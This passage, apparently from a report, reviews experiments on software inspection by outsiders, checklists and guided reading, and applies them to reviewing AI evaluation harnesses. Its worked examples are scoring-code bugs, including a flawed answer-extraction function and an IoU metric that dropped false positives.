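Carver found the same pattern in data from a 1999 graduate course at the University of Maryland. In each pair of students, one inspected a requirements document while the other took notes, and then they swapped roles to inspect a design. The documents described either the parking garage system or the Loan Arranger, a program that bundles loans for resale to investors. Students rated their own familiarity with each domain, and Carver counted those who were "very familiar" as experts and the rest as non-experts.

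In the requirements inspections, experts found an average of 22.9% of the defects and non-experts 17.4%. In the design inspections, however, non-experts found 24.3% and experts 11.6%. Carver suggests that experts reading a design may fill its gaps from their own knowledge and so fail to report defects. Non-experts can't do this, so they go back to the requirements and notice that the design doesn't match them. Requirements inspectors have no earlier document to check against, so those who know the domain have the advantage.

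The data can hardly support this explanation, as a breakdown by document shows. It is still plausible, and if true it would be encouraging for outside reviewers, who would often have a benchmark's paper to compare with its code.

| Document | Average found by experts | Average found by non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loan requirements | No readers | 17.4% (8 readers) |
| Garage requirements | 22.9% (6 readers) | No readers |
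| Loan design | No readers | 25.1% (7 readers) |
| Garage design | 11.6% (6 readers) | 18.6% (1 reader) |

Hardly any of the students were experts on bundling loans, and nearly all knew about parking garages, so the experts and non-experts read almost entirely different documents. The figures would look much the same if the defects in the garage design were harder to find than those in the loan design. The only direct comparison is on the garage design, where six experts did worse than one non-expert.

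Carver acknowledges the problem for the requirements inspections, where the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.33). The design result looks much stronger (p = 0.002), but the low p-value doesn't establish whether the readers or the documents caused the difference. In the same data, students with industrial experience of inspections found 9.9% of the design defects and those without it found 22.5%, which is also a statistically significant difference. The documents seem a more likely cause of this than experience making people worse at inspecting, since all four experienced students read the garage design, while seven of the other ten read the loan design.

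The evidence has other weaknesses. Students rated their own familiarity with parking garages, and "very familiar" may mean little more than having parked in them. Some pairs stopped dividing the work and inspected the document together, so they did not use only the official inspector's knowledge. Carver also notes that most of his data came from students, that other researchers had collected much of it for different purposes, and that planted defects may not resemble natural ones. He calls the two findings "potential hypotheses" and says his aim was to generate hypotheses, not to test them.

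Carver looked for further evidence in four small repeats of the NASA experiment at the University of São Paulo, all using requirements documents. Three of them recorded domain knowledge, and in all three, inspectors with a checklist found more defects if they knew the domain. Other inspectors used perspective-based reading, which gives each person a detailed task such as writing test cases. Among them, those who knew the domain less found more defects in all but one comparison. Carver suggests that people with a checklist have to rely on what they already know, whereas a procedure guides them. If he is right, good instructions could partly replace domain knowledge even without a reference document. But the Brazilian checklist was itself more procedural than the original, and the groups with more and less domain knowledge were very uneven in size. In one of the three experiments, most people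 knew the cash machine domain well and very few knew the parking garage.

Testing experience helped more consistently than other kinds of experience. In Brazil, people who had worked as testers found more defects in most comparisons, and Carver recommends choosing inspectors with testing experience. In the NASA results, developers with testing experience also tended to find more defects when using their normal method, but the effect was not reliable. Testers are used to looking for ways a program might fail, and an outsider can have that habit without knowing anything about AI.

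### Inspectors without computing degrees

The Maryland comparison had 14 inspectors for each type of document. A later experiment at Microsoft had over 70, all professionals. In *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008) had these professionals inspect requirements and compared the results with their education and work history. Inspectors with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees. A master's degree, a doctorate and previous industrial experience made no significant difference, and the only experience that helped was having written requirements.

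Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. Again, people with degrees related to software engineering were less effective. Inspectors' company, experience and English also affected the results. The finding about degrees is unlikely to be a fluke, since it appeared in two experiments in different countries. However, the experiments shared an author, and the second reused the first's materials with some changes, so a flaw in those materials could have affected both.

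The people without computing degrees worked in software, many of them presumably for years, so this result doesn't prove that outsiders make better inspectors. Participants' degrees also weren't randomly assigned. Someone who gets a job at Microsoft with a degree in history or physics may have had to be unusually capable, and in that case the experiment compared two differently selected groups.

Alternatively, people from other subjects may read prose more closely, or be less inclined to imagine a sensible implementation and overlook that the text never asked for it. That would resemble Carver's account of experts who fill in gaps. But a computing degree teaches someone how to build software rather than the domain the software is for, and an accounting graduate might know more about payroll than a computer scientist does. The result is therefore compatible with domain knowledge being useful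 in requirements inspections, as the 2001 field study by Mithas and colleagues also suggested.

The safest conclusion for someone hiring reviewers is that a computer science degree is not a good basis for choosing people to read documents, and a long career is not a reliable one. Experience writing the kind of document under review may be better. For an evaluation harness, the equivalent might be having written a scoring program or a specification for one, though no one has tested this.

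The effect of English is less surprising. The Brazilian inspectors, who spoke Portuguese, read documents in English, and those who rated their English reading more highly generally found more defects. A reviewer will get less help from a benchmark's paper if they have trouble with the language it is written in.

### Mixed backgrounds and mixed methods in a team

Outsiders could also be useful as part of a team if they miss different defects from everyone else. A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. If one team finds 35% of the defects and nine teams work independently, the share that at least one of them finds should be

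1 − (1 − 0.35)⁹ ≈ 0.98

*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) cites an experiment in which a team of three found 35% of the defects, but nine teams together found only 78%, fewer than the formula predicts. The teams were students from the same degree programme using the same method, and the article attributes the shortfall to their shared training. Part of the shortfall may simply be because some defects are hard for everyone to find, whatever they studied.

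To test whether variety helps, the researchers recruited 23 undergraduates at Ohio State University. Eleven were studying computer science and engineering, ten electrical engineering and two another branch of engineering, and all of them could program. Over three days they had five training sessions, six practice sessions and six test sessions. In each test they compared a software specification with a reference document listing what the system's users needed. Some used a checklist. Others used a tool to run a model of the specification under many scenarios, then examined the output for mistakes. The defects had occurred naturally, and the researchers had estimated their total number with capture-recapture.

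The students worked alone. The researchers then combined the students' lists to form imaginary teams, and counted a defect as missed if nobody in the team had reported it. The table gives the average share of defects that pairs missed. The two figures in its first row are for the two majors.

| Pairs | Short specifications | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same major, both using the checklist | 13% and 16% | 44% and 46% | 55% and 56% |
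| Different majors, both using the checklist | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Any majors, both using the checklist | 15% | 50% | 53% |
| Any majors, both using the tool | 5% | 26% | 29% |
| Any majors, one using each method | 3% | 22% | 25% |

Mixing majors made no significant difference with either method or any document length. Mixing methods always helped, even compared with pairs in which both students used the tool, the more effective method. In teams of four working on long specifications, all-checklist teams missed 37% of the defects, all-tool teams 14% and mixed teams 7%. The tool was better at revealing missing and superfluous requirements, and the checklist at revealing incorrect ones.

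The researchers think majors made no difference because everyone had the same training, documents and method, which together outweighed what their degrees had taught them. That would be encouraging for outside review, because a commissioner can supply all three. The students also seem to have learned the methods quickly, since their performance improved over the first three rounds with each method and then levelled off.

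The evidence that background doesn't matter is weaker than the article suggests. On short specifications, the 100 different pairs for each method came from only 21 students, so they were not 100 independent results. For students using the tool on short specifications, the tests had a power of only 12% and 18%, so they would usually miss a difference as large as the one observed. The experiment also compared two kinds of engineering student, whose backgrounds are not very different. Neither group had worked in the domains of the specifications, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining an outsider with an expert.

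The researchers also tried to separate defects missed through lack of knowledge from those missed through a lapse. Among one set of pairs using the checklist on short specifications, the average student missed 39% of the defects. The researchers attributed 34 percentage points of this to missing knowledge and five to lapses. If the same were true of outsiders reading a harness, asking them to concentrate harder would help them find few additional errors.

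However, the classification is crude. The researchers counted a miss as a lapse only if the student had found another defect in the same document, another in the same function or a closely related one, and another of the same type in an earlier session. Most functions contained three defects or fewer. A student who knew enough to find a function's only defect but overlooked it could easily fail the second condition. The researchers would then have recorded the miss as a lack of knowledge.

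### Experiments on ideas and interviews

Berry has argued for years that ignorance of a domain can be useful in software projects, and he found early support in Burkinshaw's advice at a 1969 NATO conference: "Get some intelligent ignoramus to read through your documentation and try the system". Burkinshaw added that intelligent people do not stay ignorant for long, so projects should treat ignorance as a scarce resource. An outsider who reviews the same evaluation harness every month will soon share some of its developers' assumptions.

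Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested a related idea with teams of three, mostly students. Each team had half an hour to suggest features for a word processor that handles text running in both directions, as when an English term appears in a Persian sentence. The researchers chose this product after pilot studies with a university admissions system and a tool for tracing requirements, in which even people who called themselves ignorant of the domain knew something about it. With two-directional text, speakers of languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Persian nearly always knew the domain, while other people rarely did.

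Niknafs and Berry compared teams in which everyone knew the domain with teams that included people who did not. They found some support for mixed teams but call their results "not conclusive". Educational background had a clearer effect, and their main conclusion is that a team benefits from a member who is ignorant of the domain but trained in computer science or software engineering. That is fairly close to the definition of an outsider in this context. Computing graduates did worse in the Microsoft experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. A brainstorming team succeeds by producing many ideas, including ones that nobody adopts, while an inspection team has to show that something is wrong.

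The same paper describes Mehrotra's survey of software managers. The managers considered domain knowledge necessary for inspecting requirements, but thought ignorance of it could help as well. They thought both were helpful for inspecting test plans and user manuals. These are opinions, though they come from people who had seen many projects.

Domain knowledge had a small benefit in an experiment on interviewing. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo asked 14 master's students in Madrid to find out what a customer wanted from a new system. Each student held two interviews of about half an hour with a researcher playing the customer, one about a familiar domain and one about an unfamiliar one, and then wrote down what each system had to do. Aranda and colleagues counted how many of the relevant facts each student recorded. Three months later,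 after a course on requirements, 13 of the students repeated the exercise with two new systems.

| | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| First round, customer A | 28% | 25% |
| First round, customer B | 48% | 51% |
| Second round, customer A | 46% | 40% |
| Second round, customer B | 85% | 62% |

Neither round alone showed a significant overall effect of domain knowledge, but the two combined showed a small one. The customer made a much bigger difference. Students who interviewed customer B recorded far more than those who interviewed customer A, whether or not they knew the domain. The true effect of knowledge may be somewhat larger than the experiment found, because ten of the 13 students in the second round said they were familiar with stock trading, the domain meant to be unfamiliar.

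Although interviews differ from inspections, outside reviewers may have to conduct something like an interview. They don't know how a harness is supposed to behave, so they will have questions for its authors. A helpful author could make up for much of the knowledge they lack, but an author who gives short or vague answers could waste even an expert's time.

Aranda and colleagues also cite a survey by McAllister in which customers said that analysts with domain knowledge made assumptions about what the customers needed. This fits Carver's explanation of why experts might overlook design defects. But the complaint was about interviews, and none of these experiments recorded what experts were thinking when they did not report a defect.

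### From documents to evaluation code

Almost all of this evidence concerns prose and diagrams. Code could be easier for an outsider to check, because it is unambiguous and a reviewer who doubts a line can run it on an example. But the reviewer has to work out what the code does before comparing it with anything, which is harder in an unfamiliar codebase. Of the studies described here, only Dow and Murphy's included code inspections by people who lacked knowledge of the product.

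The knowledge that outsiders lacked also varied between experiments: a computing degree, familiarity with parking garages, or the ability to read Persian or Hebrew. None of these is much like knowing how people test AI models. In the Microsoft experiment, a history graduate who has spent ten years building evaluation harnesses would count as an outsider and a computer scientist who has never seen one would not, even though the history graduate would know far more about harnesses.

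The prediction that survives these objections is that outsiders should do best, relative to people who know AI evaluation, on the parts of a harness that have a reference document. The experiments give it limited support. Carver's design result fits the prediction but could be due to the documents. The nuclear experiment found no effect of background when everyone had a reference document, but it had no comparison group without one. A proper test would have to vary both the reviewer's knowledge and the presence of a reference document, and no experiment did. The better reason to believe the prediction is still that inspecting with a reference document is largely a matter of comparing two texts.

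Suppose a benchmark has 100 history questions and 300 law questions, and its paper defines the overall score as the average of the two subject scores. A model answers 90% of the history questions and 50% of the law questions correctly, so its score should be 70%. The harness instead divides all correct answers by all questions and reports 60%. An outsider comparing the code with the paper should notice the difference. An expert who has seen many harnesses calculate a score the second way might recognise the line and move on, which would be the mistake that Carver attributes to experts.

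A reference document may not show which calculation is correct. If the paper specifies only "accuracy", for example, both calculations are defensible and the outsider can only ask the author. The document can also be wrong. If the paper gives a poor rule for extracting answers, code that follows the rule will pass the comparison. Checking the rule itself is more like inspecting requirements, where there is no higher document to compare against and domain knowledge probably helps. The same is true of checking the benchmark's reference answers, unless the benchmark cites a source for each one.

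The result for mixed methods suggests that a commissioner could give outside reviewers different tasks instead of looking for people with different degrees. One reviewer might compare the scoring code with the paper line by line, while another marks a sample of real replies by hand and looks for differences from the harness's scores. The second reviewer might notice the dollar signs and commas in the replies, which are not covered in either the code or the paper.

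## Controlled experiments on checklists and guided reading

Anyone who gives outside reviewers different tasks must also decide how much to explain. Written instructions on where to look and what to try could make up for some of what reviewers don't know. Researchers have compared types of written instructions since the 1990s, mostly using requirements and design documents, and their results conflict.

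### Four ways to read a document

Suppose the requirements for a cash machine include this sentence: "The machine shall refuse any withdrawal that takes a customer over the daily limit of $500."

In unguided reading, which researchers call ad hoc, the reader goes through the document and writes down whatever looks wrong. The reader may have a list of fault types, but no advice on how to find them.

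A checklist gives readers questions to answer, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", an example from Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Every reader usually gets the same list, as Fagan's inspectors did, and has to work out how to answer each question.

In scenario-based reading, each reader follows a procedure for finding one class of fault. One reader might list every quantity in the document, such as a dollar limit, and check that its units and permitted values agree wherever it appears. A second reader would look for functions that do the wrong thing, and a third for functions that are missing or ambiguous.

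In perspective-based reading, each reader takes the position of someone who will use the document and builds something from it. A designer sketches a design, a user drafts a manual and a tester writes test cases. For the cash machine, the tester might invent a customer who withdraws $400 at 11 p.m. and another $400 at 1 a.m. To finish the test, the tester has to work out whether the machine should refuse the second withdrawal, and so discovers that the sentence doesn't specify when the machine's day begins.

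In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues gave testers five questions to ask while writing each test. Is there enough information to write it? Would a similar test for another requirement give a contradictory result? Will the test yield the right value in the right units? Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently? Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about the application? Only the last question draws on domain knowledge, and the general description offers some help with it.

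### Two experiments that favoured guided reading

Porter and Votta, who also worked on the Lucent experiment, first tested scenarios on 48 graduate students in a study with Victor Basili. They then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent. Teams of three inspected the requirements for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant. The researchers knew of 26 faults in the first document and 42 in the second, none of them planted. Members had two hours to read alone, and each team then had up to two hours to meet. The table gives the average share of known faults that teams reported.

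| Method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 37% (13 inspections) | 25% (4 inspections) |
| Checklist | 33% (8) | 16% (4) |
| Scenarios | 51% (11) | 38% (4) |

In both the student and professional groups, teams that used scenarios found the most defects. The checklist did not help the students, and the professionals who used it did significantly worse than those with no guidance. Its general questions came from several industrial checklists, and answering them may have taken time that unguided readers spent on the document.

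The scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, so broader instructions do not explain the gain. According to Basili and colleagues, concentrating on one class of fault did not make scenario readers in the student experiment worse than other readers at finding faults outside that class.

The results for professionals rest on only four inspections per method. Teams that used scenarios on the first document had to use them on the second too, because the researchers feared that the scenarios would influence any later unguided reading. One or two strong teams could therefore have raised the scenario average. The researchers also wrote the scenarios and compiled the list of known faults, so the scenarios may have suited these documents better than an outsider's instructions would.

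Professionals found fewer faults than students with every method. Most of each document was in a formal, table-based notation, and the students were taking a course in formal methods. If that explains the difference, familiarity with the notation mattered more than years of professional work. An experienced programmer who has never read an evaluation harness could be at a similar disadvantage.

The team meetings contributed little. Professionals first noticed 5.0% of the faults in the meetings, but their teams failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found while reading alone. This strengthens the case for collecting outside reviewers' findings separately.

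Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on the NASA developers whose widely varying scores Carver later re-examined. Each developer first used the usual NASA method on one everyday document and one NASA document. Two days later, the developer learned one perspective and applied it to another document of each kind. The researchers also simulated teams by combining the defect lists of three readers at a time. Teams using perspective-based reading had one reader from each perspective.

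| Documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Simulated team, usual method | Simulated team, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, 1994 | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| NASA, 1994 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| Everyday, 1995 | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| NASA, 1995 | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

For single readers, only the 1995 gain on everyday documents, which described cash machines and parking garages, was statistically significant. For simulated teams, the 1995 gains on both the everyday and the NASA documents were significant. The improvement was larger on the everyday documents. Several developers said they had been tempted to return to their usual method with the NASA documents, and readers with different perspectives found more of the same defects in those documents.

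Outsiders have no usual method for reading a harness, so guidance might help them more. But the everyday documents described things that any adult has used, so the experiment doesn't show that a perspective can replace missing domain knowledge. Part of the gain may also come from practice, because everyone used the usual method first and the new one second, and no control group used the usual method on both days.

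### The tie in Osaka

Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues found no such advantage in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*. They gave 59 third-year students at Osaka University design diagrams for either a seminar management system or a hospital system, with 15 defects planted in each set. The 21 students who used a checklist found an average of 70% of the defects, and the 38 who used perspective-based reading found 69%.

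The two percentages appear to have different denominators, because checklist readers inspected every diagram while perspective readers inspected only those relevant to their role. Checklist readers spent an average of 62.9 minutes and needed 6.2 minutes per defect, which implies about ten defects each. Perspective readers spent 51.3 minutes and needed 10.2 minutes per defect, which implies about five. Ten defects out of 15 is close to the reported 70%, but five out of 15 is 33%, so the 69% makes sense only as a share of the defects in the diagrams each reader received. The two groups were about equally thorough with what they read, but the checklist readers found roughly twice as many defects while spending about 12 more minutes.

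Simulated teams of three did better with the checklist, probably in large part because the perspective teams divided the diagrams among their members. Seven of the 15 defects were in types of diagram that only one perspective covered, so only one member of a perspective team could find them, while any of the three members of a checklist team could. If each reader independently has a 70% chance of noticing a defect, at least one of three will find it about 97% of the time. The scenario experiment also divided the work, but by type of fault, and every reader had the whole document. A commissioner who gives each outsider a different file is copying the Osaka arrangement and will have only one reader per file. Giving every outsider the scoring code and a different kind of error to look for is closer to the scenario experiment's arrangement, which worked.

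The checklists differed as well. The Osaka researchers knew the usual criticisms of checklists and wrote 20 questions with directions on where to look and how to detect a defect. Such a list shares some features with a scenario, so it differs much less from a set of perspectives than general questions differ from detailed procedures.

These differences don't explain every conflict in the literature. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite an experiment by Laitenberger and others with 18 people, also on design diagrams, in which teams using perspective-based reading were 41% more effective than teams using checklists. They also cite two results that favour checklists and are more relevant to a harness because they involve code. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood found a checklist the most effective way to inspect object-oriented code. Wohlin and others collected 21 sets of results from requirements inspections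 and ten from code inspections, and checklists did better than both unguided and perspective-based reading.

Together, the experiments support specific instructions more strongly than any one named method. A short checklist written for scoring code, with directions for answering each question, seems a reasonable choice. A general programming checklist could be worse than no checklist, as it was for the Lucent professionals.

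### How much detail to give

After the Brazilian repeats of the NASA experiment, Carver hypothesized that detailed steps might help novices but hinder experts. Two groups of undergraduates received brief perspective instructions and mostly did slightly better than students with a checklist. Two groups with more experience received step-by-step instructions, and the most experienced group did badly with them. In that group, perspective readers found 8.7% of the defects in the garage document and 10.3% in the cash machine document, compared with 17.7% and 15.6% for checklist readers.

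Carver tested the idea in a graduate class at the University of Maryland in 2002. All the students inspected the garage requirements from a tester's perspective. One version of the instructions had them write test cases in any way they knew, and the other gave them a procedure for writing them. Both included the same kind of questions to answer along the way.

| Testing experience | Instructions | Average share of defects found | After removing two outliers |
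|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year in industry | Own method | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| Little or none | Own method | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| Little or none | Step by step | 20.6% | 20.6% |

Carver expected the novices without a procedure to do worst, but they did best until he removed an exceptional score. With the outliers removed, the three groups scored similarly. There were too few experienced testers to give any of them the detailed procedure, so the study could not test whether detail hinders experts. Some students also said that most of the defects they found were obvious without any technique. If so, the document was a poor test of the instructions.

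Comments from the NASA experiment fit Carver's idea somewhat better. The less experienced developers seemed to follow the new method more closely, and one said that having a single perspective focused their questions. More experienced people were more likely to drift from the method, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Yet years of experience in the assigned role had little relation to the number of defects found.

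An outside reviewer of a harness is an expert programmer and a novice at evaluation, so even a clear result for novices and experts would be hard to apply. It seems sensible for the reviewer's guidance to skip how to read a loop but explain, for example, how a model's reply can be cut off before it reaches an answer. No experiment has tested that combination.

New reviewers could also learn by watching someone else. In *Observational Studies to Accelerate Process Experience in Classroom Studies*, Carver, Shull and Basili put 26 graduate students into 13 pairs. One student in each pair inspected a requirements document from a user's perspective while the other took notes and checked that the inspector followed the procedure. They then swapped roles and moved to a second document. The documents covered parking garages, which most of the students knew about, and bundling loans for resale, which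 most did not.

Watching an inspection made no difference on average. Students who inspected first found 15.8% of the defects, and those who watched first found 15.7%. The exception was students with no industrial experience of writing or reviewing requirements, who found 12.5% of the defects in the loan document without watching and 31.5% after watching. In a 2006 journal article on the study, *Can observational techniques help novices overcome the software inspection learning curve?*, the same researchers concluded that observation seemed to help only people with little experience who were reading about an unfamiliar domain.

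That describes an outsider well, but the result comes from only seven students. The researchers compared different pairs, and arranging the figures by pair suggests another explanation.

| Inexperienced students | First inspection, without watching | Second inspection, after watching |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs | 12.5% (loans) | 10.3% (garage) |
| Three pairs | 23.5% (garage) | 31.5% (loans) |

The three pairs did better than the four on both documents, including the garage document, which they inspected without having watched anyone. The three pairs may have had more able students. Carver, Shull and Basili suggest instead that watching an effective inspection taught the observers more. Eleven of the 13 pairs said that watching had been useful, so watching may at least give new reviewers some confidence.

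### Active design reviews

The idea of giving reviewers separate, specific jobs goes back to *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985). Parnas and Weiss were working at the US Naval Research Laboratory on new flight software for the A-7E aircraft. They thought conventional reviews gave people too many documents, asked them about matters outside their competence and let anyone who felt unsure stay silent.

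Their alternative starts with a written description of the knowledge each part of the review needs, and reviewers are chosen only after that. After a short overview, each reviewer answers a questionnaire on the part of the design that suits their expertise. The designers read the answers and discuss them with reviewers individually or in small groups, and reviewers may have to defend what they wrote.

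Parnas and Weiss wanted several kinds of reviewer for the software that dealt with the aircraft's devices. Experts on a device, who did not have to be programmers, judged whether the designers' assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced the device. Avionics programmers checked whether the assumptions were consistent with the functions in the design. These programmers needed good logical minds but no experience with the particular devices, so they were outsiders to the devices but not to avionics. Parnas and Weiss thought that not having information about the devices "may be advantageous."

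Parnas and Weiss worded their questions so that reviewers had to show they had read the material. They asked, "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer, a reviewer has to find and name the assumptions or report that they are missing. A reviewer asked only whether any assumption justifies the function could say yes without checking.

This only works if the designers have written down their assumptions, which Parnas and Weiss required for every module. Harness developers could do the same with statements such as "each reply contains one final answer" or "the server returns replies in the order of the questions." Reviewers could then look for code that relies on an unlisted assumption, while someone with evaluation knowledge decides whether the listed assumptions are realistic.

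Parnas and Weiss report finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts and made no controlled comparison. Porter and Votta's scenario experiment is better evidence because they took their idea from active design reviews and measured the result.

### Six questions about one scoring function

A questionnaire for a harness could follow the same pattern. Imagine a chemistry benchmark whose questions all have numerical answers. Its documentation gives these rules:

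- The model ends its reply with a line such as "Answer: 4.2". If there are several such lines, the last one counts.
- Answers can be negative or in scientific notation, such as -3.5 or 2.5e-4.
- A reply is correct if its value is within 1% of that question's reference answer.
- A reply without an answer line is wrong.
- The score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly.

The harness scores the replies as follows:

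```
correct = 0
scored = 0
for reply, target in zip(replies, targets):
    found = re.search(r"Answer: (\d+\.?\d*)", reply)
    if found:
        scored += 1
        value = float(found.group(1))
        if abs(value - target) <= 0.01:
            correct += 1
score = 100 * correct / scored
```

The code runs and produces a plausible percentage. An outsider who knows Python, or is willing to try a few examples, could answer five questions about it.

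| Question for the reviewer | What the code does | What the documentation requires |
|---|---|---|
| A reply has two answer lines. Which one does the code read? | The first | The last |
| What does the code read from "Answer: -3.5" and from "Answer: 2.5e-4"? | Nothing, and 2.5 | -3.5 and 0.00025 |
| The reference answer is 250. What is the lowest value the code accepts? | 249.99 | 247.5 |
| Ten of 200 replies have no answer line. What number does the code divide by? | 190 | 200 |
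| The reply to question 7 is missing from the list. Which reference answer does the code use for the reply to question 8? | The one for question 7 | The one for question 8 |

Every row reveals a silent error. None of the questions can be answered with a simple yes, and each gives the reviewer a specific case to work through. But the questions are hard to write unless you already suspect the errors. A programmer new to the field might never imagine a reply with two answer lines, whereas anyone who has read many replies has seen a model give one answer and then a different one. Someone with evaluation knowledge would have to write the questions or draw them from records of past defects, and then any number of outsiders could use them.

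A sixth question is "For which items could an answer within 1% still be wrong?" Some items might ask for a pH, which measures acidity on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold change in the concentration of hydrogen ions. If the reference answer is 7, the 1% rule accepts anything from 6.93 to 7.07, but an error of 0.07 puts the concentration off by about 15% to 17%. The rule would reject an error that large if the item asked for the concentration itself. A chemist would probably object to the rule, but to an outsider the margin would look strict, and the code would apply it correctly once someone had repaired the third error in the table.

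## Defects recorded in evaluation harnesses and the knowledge needed to see them

Plenty of public records of past defects are available to base review questions on. Many harnesses are open source, and their users post bug reports, questions and requests as issues on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues collected the issues for the 57 harnesses in their study and described several defects in enough detail to ask what a reviewer would have needed to know to find them.

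### How Zhao and colleagues counted problems

The researchers took 45 harnesses from a community list of machine-learning tools and found another 12 by searching GitHub for projects with at least 500 stars (a measure of popularity) and recent activity. By January 6, 2026, users had posted 19,638 issues about the 57 harnesses.

Two of the researchers separately labelled a random sample of 377 issues by workflow stage and root cause. They agreed on 91.8% of the workflow labels but only 78% of the root causes, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They then revised instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels mostly matched their own, and used it to label the remaining issues. In all, 16,560 issues concerned running evaluations.

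| Root cause | Share of issues | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unimplemented feature | 24.3% | The harness lacks something the user needs |
| Documentation | 20.3% | Instructions are missing, incomplete or out of date |
| Validation gap | 17.2% | The harness accepts invalid data or handles errors badly |
| Algorithmic error | 8.3% | The code runs but calculates a wrong result |
| External dependency | 7.6% | A change in someone else's library or service breaks the harness |
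| Configuration error | 7.0% | A setting is missing, has a bad default or does not reach the code that uses it |
| Environment | 5.2% | The harness fails on some machines or software versions |
| Architecture | 3.3% | The basic design prevents a needed change |
| Interface mismatch | 3.0% | Two components expect different data or formats |
| Resources | 2.9% | The harness mishandles memory, processors or files |

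The root causes the model assigned matched the researchers' agreed labels 89.3% of the time. The researchers seem to have used the same sample to refine the instructions, so the match may be worse for the other issues. An error rate of about one label in ten also matters more for small categories such as algorithmic errors, whose true share could be noticeably higher or lower than 8.3%.

Many of these issues are not defects. The two largest categories, missing features and poor documentation, account for 44.5% of the total, and a reviewer looking for wrong scores could ignore nearly all of those issues. But missing features can be hard to distinguish from defects. One lm_eval user reported that an evaluation crashed when it ran on several graphics processors, and the researchers labelled this an unimplemented feature because the harness had no code for splitting a model across processors.

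Algorithmic errors come closest to the defects that a reviewer of a harness would look for. Of the roughly 1,370 reported, 54.3% were in the assessment stage (43.3% in scoring individual answers and 11.0% in calculating averages). A reviewer with only a day should therefore start with the scoring code, but nearly half of the reported algorithmic errors were outside the assessment stage.

They were most common in harnesses that test a single ability, such as writing code or retrieving documents. These averaged about 41 algorithmic errors each, compared with 21 for general benchmark suites and nine for libraries that compute one metric. Zhao and colleagues suggest that specialised scoring rules have fewer other implementations to check against. If so, the harnesses with the most scoring errors are also the ones where an outsider would have the least to compare the code with. (These averages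 come from the study's chart, which is consistent with its overall totals. Some percentages in its text are not.)

### Errors that nobody reports

Everyone affected by a crash notices it, but a silent error gets reported only if someone doubts a plausible score and investigates. Suppose a harness has 20 faults that crash it and 20 silent ones, and users report 90% of the crashes but only 10% of the silent errors. The issue list will contain 18 crashes and two silent errors, so silent errors will appear to make up a tenth of the faults when they are half.

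Most harnesses also lack features that would help users suspect a defect, such as an alert when a score drops between runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some defects are never reported in the issue lists.

A direct search for faults produced a very different mix. *LogicHunter* (2026) describes a tool that found 40 previously unknown bugs in three frameworks for building AI agents. Of these, 32 were silent failures and eight raised unexpected errors. Other test-generation tools, using their original ways of judging results, found no bugs in the same frameworks. The 80% share of silent failures does not carry over to evaluation harnesses, because agent frameworks are a different kind of software and a tool designed to find logical errors will find many silent ones. But the result does show that many silent failures can remain in popular software after users have reported the bugs they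 noticed.

The 8.3% figure for algorithmic errors is not an estimate of silent errors either, because some algorithmic errors produce absurd scores that people notice immediately. Silent errors can also belong to other categories, such as a setting that has no effect or two components that expect different formats.

Issue lists could also make outside review look more promising than it is. Users often discover a silent error because the harness's output differs from a published result or another program's output. Recorded errors are therefore more likely than unrecorded ones to have an outside reference to check against, and outsiders should do best on errors of that kind.

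### An overlap score that left out false alarms

In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels of a picture belong to each kind of object. The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU: the area that the model and the reference both mark as an object, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. Keras' *Image segmentation metrics*, the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, gives the formula:

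IoU = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A true positive is an object pixel the model marked correctly, a false positive is a pixel it marked by mistake, and a false negative is an object pixel it missed. Leaving false positives out of the denominator turns the formula into recall, which measures only how much of the object the model found.

Zhao and colleagues report that this happened in a metric from Evaluate, a library by the AI company Hugging Face. The scores looked plausible, and the error came to light when a user checked them against another implementation. The published code, in Hugging Face's *Mean IoU*, shows how it can happen. For one class of object, a simplified version looks like this:

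```
keep = (truth != ignored)
guess = guess[keep]
truth = truth[keep]
overlap = sum((guess == cat) & (truth == cat))
union = sum(guess == cat) + sum(truth == cat) - overlap
iou = overlap / union
```

The first line finds the pixels whose reference label is not on the ignored list, and the next two discard the rest. The fourth counts the pixels labeled cat in both the model's output and the reference. The fifth correctly calculates the union by adding the two cat areas and subtracting the overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice.

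Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 20 of which show a cat. The model marks 40 pixels as cat: the 20 that show the cat and 20 in the background. The IoU should be 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. But if the user has told the program to ignore the background, the first three lines discard all 80 background pixels, including the 20 false positives. The overlap and the union are then both 20, so the score is 100%. A model that marked the whole picture as cat would also get 100%.

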